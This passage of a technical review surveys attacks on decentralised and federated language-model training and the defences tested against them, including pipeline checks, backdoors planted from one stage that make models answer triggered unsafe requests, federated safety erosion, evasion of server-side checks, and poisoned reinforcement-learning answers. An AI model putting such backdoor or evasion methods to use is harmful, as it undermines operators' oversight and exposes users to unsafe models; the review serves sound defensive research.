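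- With 1.2 billion parameters and 64 participants, it caught nobody who added such noise. The loss rose from 3.72 to 3.74 when the noise was in the activations and to 3.81 when it was in the gradients. Against participants who sent old activations, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of the participants it accused were malicious. Since 37.5% of participants were malicious, accusing everyone would have given the same precision.
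- With 4 billion parameters and 176 participants, it caught 69% of the attackers in a mix of attacks on activations. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

Most of these losses are close to normal, so SENTINEL still prevented the collapse seen in unprotected runs. But its detection rates on one model do not carry over to another without retuning.

The malicious shares also overstate how many participants attacked at once. In the main experiments, only a quarter of the attackers, six of the 128 participants, started at the same time, and SENTINEL could often ban one group before the next began. In a 30,000-step run, half of the participants in each stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time, and the final loss on C4 was 3.36 instead of 3.35.

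The researchers tested collusion by having more attackers start at the same time. With three malicious participants out of eight per stage, detection worked well until more than about 60% of them attacked simultaneously, after which false accusations rose sharply. The attackers coordinated only their timing, so the test doesn't show what would happen if attackers in different stages designed their false outputs to work together.

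SENTINEL also caught every adaptive attacker who drifted slowly away from SENTINEL's running average, and the loss stayed between 3.82 and 3.84. Without protection, the attack raised the loss to 7.78, the same as when participants sent random values, so it was far from subtle. A harder test would be to search for the most damaging outputs that still pass all four measures, and the flipped gradient signs suggest that such outputs exist.

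Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL on 128 separate cloud machines with SWARM, a system in which coordinating machines send each batch to whichever participant is available in the next stage. The 32 coordinators acted as checkers, and each kept its own running averages. Under a mix of attacks on activations and gradients, SENTINEL caught two thirds of the attackers and flagged no honest participants. Training continued normally for all 2,500 steps, while an unprotected run broke down.

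Flexible routing creates a new risk, however, because an undetected attacker eventually serves every coordinator and can distort all of their running averages. The coordinators might then accuse every honest participant in the attacker's stage. In a fixed grid, where each participant always sends to the same partner, false accusations would at worst spread along a single chain.

SENTINEL does not check the periodic averaging of parameters among participants who hold copies of the same stage. When the researchers replaced this averaging with two robust aggregation rules, Krum and Bulyan, the loss under mixed attacks was 3.87 and 3.88, respectively. This shows that SENTINEL can run alongside such rules, but the attackers in the test tampered only with activations and gradients between stages. The combination remains untested against attackers who also corrupt the averaging.

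### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem behind SENTINEL is meant to guarantee that undetected attackers do limited harm. Its proof has three steps. First, it shows that a false output passes the check if it differs from the honest output by at most

ε = τ / (L(1 + γ))

where τ is the threshold, γ is the malicious share in the stage and L measures how strongly the score reacts to changes in the output. Second, if all the undetected changes are this small, they can shift the stage's gradient by at most

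ζ = γ · G · ε

where G measures how much the rest of the model can amplify a change. If each of ten later stages could amplify it by a factor of 1.5, they would contribute a factor of about 58 to G. Third, after T steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

A/T + Bζ² + Cσ²

where σ² is the noise in honest gradients, and A, B and C depend on the model and the training settings. The first term disappears as training continues. The second is the attackers' contribution, which remains but shrinks if the operator lowers τ.

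The step from ε to ζ has a gap, because the proof shows that small changes pass the check, but the conclusion requires that all changes that pass are small. Suppose the running average is 0, the honest value is 1 and the attacker sends −1. Both values are 1 away from the average, so any threshold that accepts the honest value also accepts the false one, even though they differ by 2. Flipping gradient signs follows the same pattern, so the theorem does not explain why that attack did limited damage.

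A weaker guarantee does hold if SENTINEL uses an ordinary distance. If it accepts only outputs within r of the running average, an accepted false output can differ from an acceptable honest one by at most 2r. But r must be large enough to cover the normal variation between pieces of text, so the operator cannot make this bound arbitrarily small.

Besides using a changing threshold, the experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. The proof requires scores that change gradually, but the sign flip ratio jumps when a value moves from just above zero to just below it. The proof also covers gradient descent with momentum, whereas the researchers used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Like the theorems on aggregation rules, the theorem does not rule out backdoors.

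### When a stage loses its honest majority

SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half of the participants in each stage are malicious. An operator does not know who they are, so Dolatabadi and colleagues consider random assignment to stages. They prove that every stage has an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious participants, b, satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

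where p is the number of stages, d is the number of participants per stage and ε is now the accepted probability of failure. For the main set-up, with d = 8, p = 16 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is

64 − 16 × √(4 × ln 1,600) ≈ 64 − 87 = −23

The theorem gives no guarantee for the paper's main set-up, because the number of attackers it allows there is negative. With 16 participants per stage, it covers five attackers among 256 participants. Covering a malicious share of 25% would require about 60 participants per stage, or 960 in total.

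The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation allows more attackers. If each participant is malicious independently with the same probability, as the proof assumes, the main set-up can tolerate an average of about seven attackers among 128 with a 1% risk that some stage lacks an honest majority. That is still far below the 25% used in the experiments, at which the risk would be about 86%. The researchers avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious participants in each stage, so their results do not show how SENTINEL performs when participants are assigned to stages at random.

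Open participation could make the problem worse. An attacker who could choose a stage, or keep leaving and rejoining until the system assigned the right one, would need only four of that stage's eight accounts to remove its honest majority. That is about 3% of the 128 accounts in the whole run.

### A backdoor from a single stage

The attacks on SENTINEL were meant to disrupt training, so the loss showed whether they succeeded. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who wanted ordinary training to succeed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They took a language model with 1 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to refuse unsafe requests, divided it into four equal stages, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could change its parameters, but saw neither the training text nor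 the model's answers.

The attack barely changed the validation loss, which measures performance on text held back from training. But the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained the attacker's trigger. A model fine-tuned without an attack answered about 20% of unsafe requests, probably because fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. A separate language model judged whether the answers were safe.

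The researchers then gave the attacked model further safety training on examples of proper responses to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe requests. An operator who noticed a general loss of safety after fine-tuning might do this even without suspecting a backdoor, but it would not reliably remove the trigger.

The experiment covered one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one trigger. The attacker also knew the original model and which layers it would receive. The original model is easy to know when a group fine-tunes a public one. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know its layers in advance could prepare for every possible stage, though this would take more work.

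Neither team tested SENTINEL against such a backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors out of scope, and Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence during training. Gensyn, the company where two of the latter researchers work, doubts that checks based on training behaviour would help, because the attack leaves performance on the intended task intact (*Backdoor in the Middle*). This doubt is plausible but unproven, since activations might change noticeably even when the loss does not.

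SENTINEL's assumptions would fail in this set-up. The attacker was the only participant in its stage, so a running average for that stage would consist entirely of the attacker's outputs. If seven honest participants had held copies of the stage, averaging their parameters with the attacker's would have diluted the changes, but the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would have survived. Without such copies, the attacker alone sets the parameters of a quarter of the finished model's layers.

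Recomputation is more promising in principle. The attacker's parameters no longer follow from the prescribed training, so a neighbour who independently updated a copy of the same layers would get different results. But a neighbour who received the updated parameters from the attacker would find no discrepancy. Whether Lu and colleagues' method would detect the attack therefore depends on how the copies are updated, and it would still require participants to do much of the work twice.

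## Experiments on shared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The single-stage backdoor required a model split across several machines. In most shared fine-tuning, every participant instead holds the whole model and sends updates, as in federated learning. The starting model already works and has usually learned to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can try to undo that training. In shared reinforcement learning, participants may send only written answers, which the other participants use to train their models.

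Fine-tuning every parameter of a language model takes a lot of memory, so groups usually train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. In the most common method, LoRA, each large matrix W₀ of the original model stays fixed, and the model uses

W₀ + (α/r)BA

in its place. Here B and A are two narrow matrices that the participant trains, r is their width, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, the participant sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter this small can still change the model's answers to any input.

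### Wearing down safety training

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested attackers who simply fine-tune on harmful conversations. Ten participants with 500 examples each fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B over 100 rounds, and the server picked three of them for each round. Another language model then judged the finished model's answers to harmful requests. When all the participants were honest, 76% of the answers were safe. This fell to 21% with two malicious participants and 8% with five. Scores on a general test of helpfulness showed no matching decline.

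With three malicious participants, the aggregation rules gave these results on two sets of ordinary conversations:

| Method | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 76% | 54% |
| Plain average | 15% | 8% |
| MultiKrum | 21% | 4% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 6% |
| FoolsGold | 18% | 8% |
| FLAME | 18% | 6% |
| Trained probe | 66% | 55% |
| Trained probe with a second adapter | 77% | 51% |

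The older rules barely helped, but the set-up put them at a disadvantage. Krum's guarantee against f attackers requires more than 2f + 2 updates per round, so three updates are too few to cover even one attacker. In about 18% of rounds, the server would also pick at least two of the three malicious participants, making most of that round's updates malicious.

The probe is a simple classifier that uses the changes to the adapter in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that they are malicious. Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, so it does not need an honest majority. When half of the participants were malicious, the version with a second adapter still kept 75% of answers safe.

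However, the probe was trained on other samples from the same datasets that the attackers used, so the attacks resembled its training data. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that every participant must start from the same random adapter, that a probe trained for one model may not work on another, and that its precision falls as training changes the shared model. The second adapter is meant to solve the last problem. Each participant trains it separately for the probe to inspect, and it is not included in the average. But a participant who controls its own software could train this adapter on harmless data and the averaged one on harmful data.

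An attacker may also want the model to refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants taught a shared model to refuse requests connected with particular groups, such as lawyers or gamers. General scores for helpfulness and safety began to fall when 20% of participants were malicious. Fewer attackers might therefore introduce this discrimination without affecting the scores an operator is likely to watch.

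### One participant against two checks

If a model answers harmful requests from anyone, the operator can easily detect this by sending it some. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied two server-side checks that work against such crude attacks. One discards updates that reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The other sends harmful requests to each uploaded model and discards the update if the model complies.

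Their attacker was a single participant who planted a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests that contain a trigger. In tests on three models with safety training, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, and the checks detected it only 7% of the time. The attack did not reduce the models' ordinary performance. In an earlier workshop version, Tang and colleagues had reported over 70% success and under 5% detection on two Llama models.

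Both checks missed the backdoor because they test the model on inputs that the server chooses. The malicious update preserved performance on ordinary tasks, and the model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. More test questions of the same kind would not help, as Raynal and Troncoso's argument about behaviour-based checks implies, because the server does not know the trigger.

If each malicious update had an independent 7% chance of detection, the checks would first flag the attacker after about 14 rounds on average. But the chances are probably not independent, because an update similar to one that passed is likely to pass too. The server could also only act on a first flag if the checks rarely flagged honest participants. If they flagged 7% of honest updates too, they would be no better than chance.

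### Defences that held against backdoors

Two defences from 2026 did much better in their own tests, though against different backdoors. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for updates that are too similar, as FoolsGold does. The server links any two participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each participant by its number of links, its distance from all the others, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. It gives a weight of zero to participants whose descriptions fall outside the largest group.

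The tests involved ten participants, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. FedGraph had a detection accuracy of 95.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.33%. In one series of tests on Llama 2, the attackers wanted the trigger to produce negative answers. Five versions of the attack succeeded between 44% and 92% of the time with plain averaging and between 49% and 88% with FLAME, but never with FedGraph.

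Chen, Xu and colleagues state that FedGraph consistently brings attack success below 10%, but in their detailed results, backdoors for harmful requests still reached 21% on Llama 2, and backdoors that cause refusals reached 18%. The tests with harmful requests were also easier than Tang and colleagues' test. Without a defence, Llama 2 complied with 40% to 47% of harmful requests without a trigger and 43% to 57% of those with one. The attack had mostly made the model unsafe in general, so testing it on the server with a few harmful questions would probably have revealed the problem.

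The reasoning behind FedGraph also applies only when there are at least two attackers, but Tang and colleagues used one. Coordinated attackers can hide their similarity, as Fung and colleagues found with FoolsGold.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a defence called CHORUS for peer-to-peer networks. Sixteen participants each exchanged adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds. One attacker planted a backdoor that makes the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. Without a defence, averaging the adapters spread the backdoor to participants who had never trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, its effect was almost invisible for about twelve rounds and then rose sharply. At the end, the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours was between 48% and 63% across two models and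 two datasets.

In CHORUS, each participant questions the models it receives, using two tests:

1. The receiver shows the model a few sample questions and answers. In one of them, a question with an unusual word gets a refusal. The receiver then asks a new question containing the same word. Backdoored models copy the refusal much more readily, even when the word is not the attacker's trigger. Everyone who received the same adapter shares their results, and they reject it if most of them see refusals more than 25% of the time.
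2. The receiver looks for a refusal sentence that the model may have memorised, and measures how much more likely the model is to produce it after seeing it in an example. A model that has already memorised the sentence hardly changes.

The second test uses the ratio

r = Δ(received model) / Δ(own model)

where Δ is the average rise in the log-probability of each token in the sentence. It rejects the adapter if r is below 0.1. In one case, seeing the refusal raised the log-probability by 1.07 in the receiver's own model, which makes each token almost three times as likely. In the attacker's model it changed by −0.08, so r was about −0.07.

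In the main experiments, CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter and at most 4.7% of honest ones. The backdoor's success rate fell to at most 2.2%, about the same as when the researchers told participants who the attacker was. AlignIns, a defence that compares the directions and signs of updates, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones. The main drawback of CHORUS is the extra computation, which made training take three to four times as long.

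The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the first test and trained against it. By round 15, none of the three neighbours saw enough refusals to reject the adapter on that test, but the second test still detected it. The researchers did not test an attacker who trained against both tests. CHORUS also needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours, so with three neighbours, two malicious ones could outvote the third. It detects backdoors by the refusals they cause, so it would need a different test to find Tang and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model comply when it should refuse.

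### Poisoned data without a malicious participant

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) used two 7-billion-parameter models to simulate ten honest participants who unknowingly trained on poisoned public text. When 10% of the participants' examples were poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

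The backdoor was weaker when the poisoned examples were concentrated among fewer participants. When one participant in ten had data that was 10% poisoned, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with more than 60% when four in ten did. With four in ten, 4% of all examples were poisoned, but the backdoor succeeded no more often than when 2% were poisoned and spread across all participants. One participant with some poisoned data is therefore much less dangerous than Tang and colleagues' single attacker, who controlled both the training data and how the model trained.

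In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, existing defences worked better against this threat than the paper suggests when it calls them fundamentally ineffective. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. Both failed above one half. A popular public dataset that had been poisoned could easily reach most participants, and checking their identities would not help because they are all honest.

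### How one reward credits every token

Reinforcement learning creates a different opening for an attacker, because participants can influence each other without sending any parameters. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how they compare. A simple program usually gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage

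Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose one of four answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Every token in the correct answer gets the same advantage, including any that didn't help solve the problem. If the answer begins with an advertising slogan, the model also learns to write the slogan.

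The attacker's influence depends on how many of the honest answers are correct. Suppose three of twelve answers are malicious but correct. If all nine honest answers are wrong, each malicious answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the nine are right, each malicious answer has an advantage of 0.58, and so does each correct honest answer, which doesn't contain the slogan. If all twelve are correct, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

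If all the honest answers are wrong, the combined influence of a share p of malicious answers is proportional to p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.43 at a share of 25% and 0.22 at 5%. Reducing the attacker's share to a fifth therefore only cuts its influence by about half, because correct answers earn more credit when they are rare.

### Results by the attacker's goal

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this weakness in a system like that of Amico and colleagues, in which participants share answers as text. In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, the models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. Each training step used 32 questions, with twelve answers per question. The malicious answers earned the full reward because their final results were correct.

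The attackers had four goals:

- Inserted text. The honest models learned to begin their reasoning with an irrelevant phrase. After about 40 steps, it appeared in almost 100% of their answers.
- False arithmetic. The models learned that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5, with a success rate of about 90%. Some of the remaining answers gave other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which the researchers did not count as successes.
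- A code dependency. The models learned to import an outside software library that an attacker might own. This succeeded in just over 50% of cases, partly because many programs did not need any of the library's functions.
- Longer answers. The average length more than doubled, which would make the finished model slower and more expensive to run.

Most of these attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters, but the attack on length did more damage. Withholding the correct answers from participants did not stop either of the two attacks tested this way. A standard penalty for moving too far from the original model gave little protection against inserted text and slowed useful learning.

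The behaviour appeared without a trigger, so anyone who read the models' answers would soon notice the phrase or the false sums. The code dependency is harder to recognise as an attack, because the library could work normally until its owner changed it after the model's release.

The attacks' success also depended on how participants divided the work. When each participant chose its own questions and wrote all the answers, the false arithmetic spread almost as well with a smaller share of malicious participants. When everyone answered the same questions, the inserted text failed to spread if that share was very low, because honest answers competed with malicious ones in every group of answers. Giving each question to several participants therefore offers some protection without a separate check.

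### Two ways to filter the answers

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first is a probability check, in which each participant runs a received answer through its own model. The models in the experiment always chose the next token from the 50 most likely ones, so the check rejects an answer if any token falls outside the top 50. The second is a judge, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that criticises each answer in writing and then accepts or rejects it. A rejected answer gets a reward of zero.

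| Goal | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Succeeded until about step 50, then faded |
| Code dependency | Stopped | Stopped |
| Longer answers | Not stopped | Not stopped |

According to Gensyn's summary of *Hail to the Thief*, the researchers did not succeed in using the judge on code, but the paper reports that the judge stopped the code attack completely. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, which develops RL Swarm, a system for this kind of shared training. The company therefore has an interest in showing that defences work, although the paper also reports where they failed.

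Like TOPLOC, the probability check takes little compute because the answer is already written. If everyone has the same model and follows the same rules for choosing tokens, it should rarely reject honest answers, though rounding differences between graphics cards could cause some rejections. If participants train different models, an unlikely token may come from another model, and keeping a copy of everyone's model would be impractical. The check also accepts plausible mistakes. According to Gensyn, it caught only about 20% of the false arithmetic, because a small model might well include 5 among its 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =".

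The judge works with different models but rejects many good answers. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often several judges accepted malicious answers and correct solutions from the dataset:

| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Inserted text accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with written criticism | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, without criticism | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
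| 7 billion, with criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, with criticism | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The first judge had a false-positive rate of about 25%. If 25 of 100 answers contained false arithmetic, it would reject nearly all of those 25 and about 19 of the 75 honest ones. Since a rejected answer gets a reward of zero, training may teach the model to avoid correct solutions. The largest judge accepted far more honest solutions but often failed to detect the inserted text. The researchers suspect that larger models focus on the mathematics and ignore irrelevant additions.

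A model can't simply judge the answers it will learn from. When researchers tried this, the models ended up accepting every answer, because the training rewarded correct answers but not rejecting malicious ones.

None of the attackers tried to evade either defence. An attacker who knew about the judge might add text that causes it to accept a bad answer, a possibility Blagoev and colleagues leave to future work. Some tasks and languages may also lack a judge that can assess answers well enough.

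### Why long answers get through

The attack on length passed both defences because the attacker selected long, correct answers that the trained model had written. Each token was therefore plausible under the other participants' models, and the judge found no mistakes. TOPLOC would also confirm that the right model had produced the text. Length alone does not identify an attacker, because honest participants sometimes write long answers too, especially to difficult questions.

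Blagoev and colleagues suggest a maximum length for each task. This limits the damage, but an attacker can still lengthen answers up to the maximum, and a low maximum would cut off reasoning that hard problems need.

If all participants have the same model, the organiser could also fix the random numbers used to generate each answer. With software that gives identical results on every graphics card, such as Verde's, others could then reproduce the answer exactly. An attacker could no longer generate many answers and submit the longest, provided it could not choose the random numbers. The researchers propose this check but did not build it, and it would not work if participants train different models.

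## What public training runs with open membership have shown

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would attack and how. A public training run with open membership must handle whoever joins, sometimes with money at stake. Such a run can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate, but its operator doesn't know how many participants are malicious, if any. A run tests open membership only if the operator didn't pick the participants, and some well-known runs are hard to classify on this point.

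### Which runs were open

In their report on Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues class two earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, as whitelisted. Prime Intellect, a company, organised INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model in October and November 2024. Its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power, though at first only through the company's platform. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) counts 30 independent providers, including companies and individuals, with up to 14 machines training at once. All the machines joined one private network, and the operator of such a network decides which machines can connect, so "whitelisted" is a fair label even though the invitation was public.

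The design also relied on trust, because the machines took a plain average of everyone's updates. To save bandwidth, each machine cut off values more than six standard deviations from the mean. This would not stop an attacker who multiplied every value by 1,000, because the standard deviation, and so the cutoff, would grow by the same factor.

There is less evidence on Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on Covenant-72B, also describes the earlier decentralised runs as whitelisted. But Covenant AI built Covenant-72B, so both statements come from a competitor with an interest in being the first to let anyone join.

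Anyone could join INTELLECT-2 to generate answers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe how a contributor's software automatically checks the machine, registers it on a public ledger and waits for an invitation from the operator's server. Over two weeks, contributors supplied about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted machines that updated the model, but they never sent updates themselves.

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | What outsiders sent |
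|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Providers admitted to a private network | Updates |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Whitelisted participants, according to Covenant AI | Updates |
| First Gauntlet run | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Updates |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Anyone with a suitable machine | Generated answers |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone, but competing took about eight high-end chips | Updates |
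| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Anyone | Complete models |

The two Gauntlet runs most closely match the open participation that the proofs and simulations describe, because strangers' updates went directly into the model.

### How Gauntlet ranks participants

Gauntlet is a system for scoring updates and paying for good ones. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants with tokens. Its main measure is how much an update improves the model, which Lidin and colleagues define as

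LossScoreₚ = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

where

- L is the loss, θ is the current model and Δₚ is participant p's update;
- D is a random sample of the training data;
- β is a step size smaller than the learning rate, which makes the scores less noisy.

In the one-parameter model that multiplies its input by θ, the loss is 4 when θ = 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The validator uses only the sign of each value in an update, so with β = 0.1, an honest update raises θ to 2.1. This lowers the loss to 3.24 and gives a score of 0.76. A malicious update in the opposite direction lowers θ to 1.9, which raises the loss to 4.84 and gives a score of −0.84.

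A participant's score can vary a lot from round to round, but the order of participants within a round is more reliable. Each round, the validator therefore picks a few participants at random, ranks them by LossScore and updates their long-term ratings using OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant that usually beats the others gets a high rating even if the validator rarely tests it.

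Participants can see each other's updates, so a lazy one could copy somebody else's, or register twice and submit the same work both times. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own data for the round. An update should help more on the data it came from than on other data. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

μₚ ← γμₚ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

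Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest participant's update does better on its assigned data than on other data 80% of the time, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update does no better on the copier's assigned data than on other data, so μ stays near zero. The final score is μ times the participant's rating, so the copier's score is also near zero. An attacker who trains on the assigned data and adds a few poisoned examples would probably pass this check.

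Cheaper checks cover more participants. Each participant reports two values from every block of parameters, and the validator computes

SyncScore = (1/αN) Σᵢ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(participant)|

where N is the number of reported values and α is the learning rate. Every parameter moves by α in each round, so a score of 3 means that the participant's model is roughly three rounds out of step. A participant who exceeds this limit, misses the submission window or sends a badly formatted file has its μ multiplied by 0.75. Ten failures in a row would reduce μ by 94%. This quickly removes broken or outdated machines, but a saboteur can keep a correct copy of the model and report its true values.

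The system scales the selected updates to the same length, adds them up, and keeps only the sign of each combined value. This limits how far any parameter can move in a round, but it can also help an attacker. If fourteen honest values add up to 0.02 and the attacker sends −0.05, the parameter moves a full step in the attacker's direction. Backdoors might benefit most, because honest updates do little to counteract them.

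Gauntlet pays each participant in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the group. Suppose someone with ten chips could score 10 points above the lowest with one account, or 1 point above it with each of ten accounts. The squares add up to 100 in the first case and 10 in the second, so splitting the chips would cut the person's share of the rewards roughly tenfold.

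However, the top fifteen participants have equal influence on the model, whatever their scores. A saboteur would therefore do best by dividing its chips among as many accounts as it can keep in the top fifteen. The squared rewards make this less profitable but don't prevent it.

### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In each round the system combined 15 updates, and the validators computed a LossScore for only five participants. More than 200 graphics cards took part, according to TAO Times, a newsletter for the Bittensor community.

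The model did about as well as one that the researchers trained centrally for the same number of steps. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and 59.2% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 51.0% and 58.9% for the central model. This is a better comparison than most public runs offer, but the two models may have trained on different amounts of data. The central model trained on 120 billion tokens, while participants in the open run could process as much as they liked. The researchers estimate that they processed 100 to 200 billion in total. If the total was 200 billion, the open run needed two thirds more text to reach about the same scores, and mild sabotage could account for part of that difference.

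Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour and that a participant can send one very harmful update before its score falls. Their example of the second weakness is an enormous update, which scaling to equal length makes harmless. Scaling does not protect against a harmful update of normal length, however, and the validators would often not score it in time. If 20 participants were active and the validators picked five at random, a participant in the top fifteen who turned malicious would get an average of three harmful updates into the model before one received a LossScore. A single bad score also might not push a participant with a long good record out of the top fifteen.

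The researchers say that scaling greatly reduced the effect of malicious or faulty participants in practice, but they do not say how many such participants there were or what they did. Their controlled simulation had three participants: an ordinary one, one with twice as much data, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. Gauntlet ranked them correctly, though none of the three was trying to harm the model.

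### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B began in September 2025 and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compare it with two centrally trained models of similar size and with the two whitelisted runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests:

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLM360 K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
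| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. Covenant-72B's score rules out any attack that would have severely damaged its ordinary performance. The result is impressive for a model trained on strangers' machines at home internet speeds, although Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B perhaps "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

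The scores cannot rule out milder damage, because there is no unattacked run to compare them with. On HellaSwag, the model scores 3.7 points below LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to data and training methods. That explanation is more likely, but a slow untargeted attack would produce the same kind of gap. The experiment with a single malicious pipeline stage showed that a backdoor can leave the scores unchanged.

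Late in the run, the loss stopped falling, and it resumed only after the team reduced the size of the steps from one shared model to the next. Such plateaus are common in ordinary training, and nothing suggests an attack. But smaller steps also reduce the effect of malicious updates, so the recovery doesn't show what caused the plateau.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model, which accepted at most 20 per round. Each participant whose update was used therefore had about 6% of the weight. The team counted at least 70 different account numbers over the run and treats this as a minimum for the number of participants, since an account can pass from one participant to another. But one party may have held several accounts, so there could have been far fewer than 70 independent participants.

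Even 70 honest participants would be weak evidence about the next group. If participants were a random sample and the team would have noticed every saboteur, seeing none among 70 would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with saboteurs making up 4% of such participants, or about one in a group of 24. Saboteurs also come when a model is worth attacking rather than at random, and few people had much to gain from damaging this one.

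Compression may also have made attacks easier. Each update contained only 64 values for every 4,096 parameters, normally the ones with the largest changes. An attacker could instead pick parameters that few others were changing, so honest updates would do little to offset the attack in that round. Covenant-72B scaled down updates that were unusually large compared with the median length, which would limit the total size of such a change but not which parameters it affected.

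Open participation ended with pre-training. Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model itself, using 14.8 billion tokens, to produce a chat version. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes a similar division, in which the company and a partner, Arcee AI, did the fine-tuning. Central fine-tuning gives the operator a chance to correct visible problems, but a backdoor from the open phase could survive it.

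### Faults on record

Most of the faults that the builders report were accidents. According to Covenant AI, the validator for Covenant-72B sometimes became unstable, for example by running out of memory, and participants who relied on it for the current model fell out of sync. Other participants submitted updates at the wrong time. The company improved the validator and changed the rewards to discourage late submissions. It received only participants' updates, so it had to estimate how many tokens they processed. When it noticed that participants had found ways to train faster, it gave them less time per round.

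Participation also fluctuated. Fewer people took part than the team had planned, so the team kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to extend training.

INTELLECT-1 had a more serious interruption when four of its twelve machines disappeared at once, and the operator went back to a saved copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues call such accidental losses rare, but an attacker with a third of the machines could cause the same disruption by switching them off. No check on updates would detect this in advance, because every update before the departure would be honest. Covenant-72B kept an average of about seven more participants active than it needed, so that they could quickly replace any who left. This reserve could cover the loss of a few participants, but perhaps not the loss of a party that held half the places.

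### Cheating for reward and sabotage

A participant who cheats for reward wants to be paid without doing the work, and any harm to the model is a side effect, whereas a saboteur intends to harm the model. Under Gauntlet, a saboteur would even earn tokens for honest work done while preparing an attack. A system that discourages cheating for reward may therefore do little to prevent sabotage.

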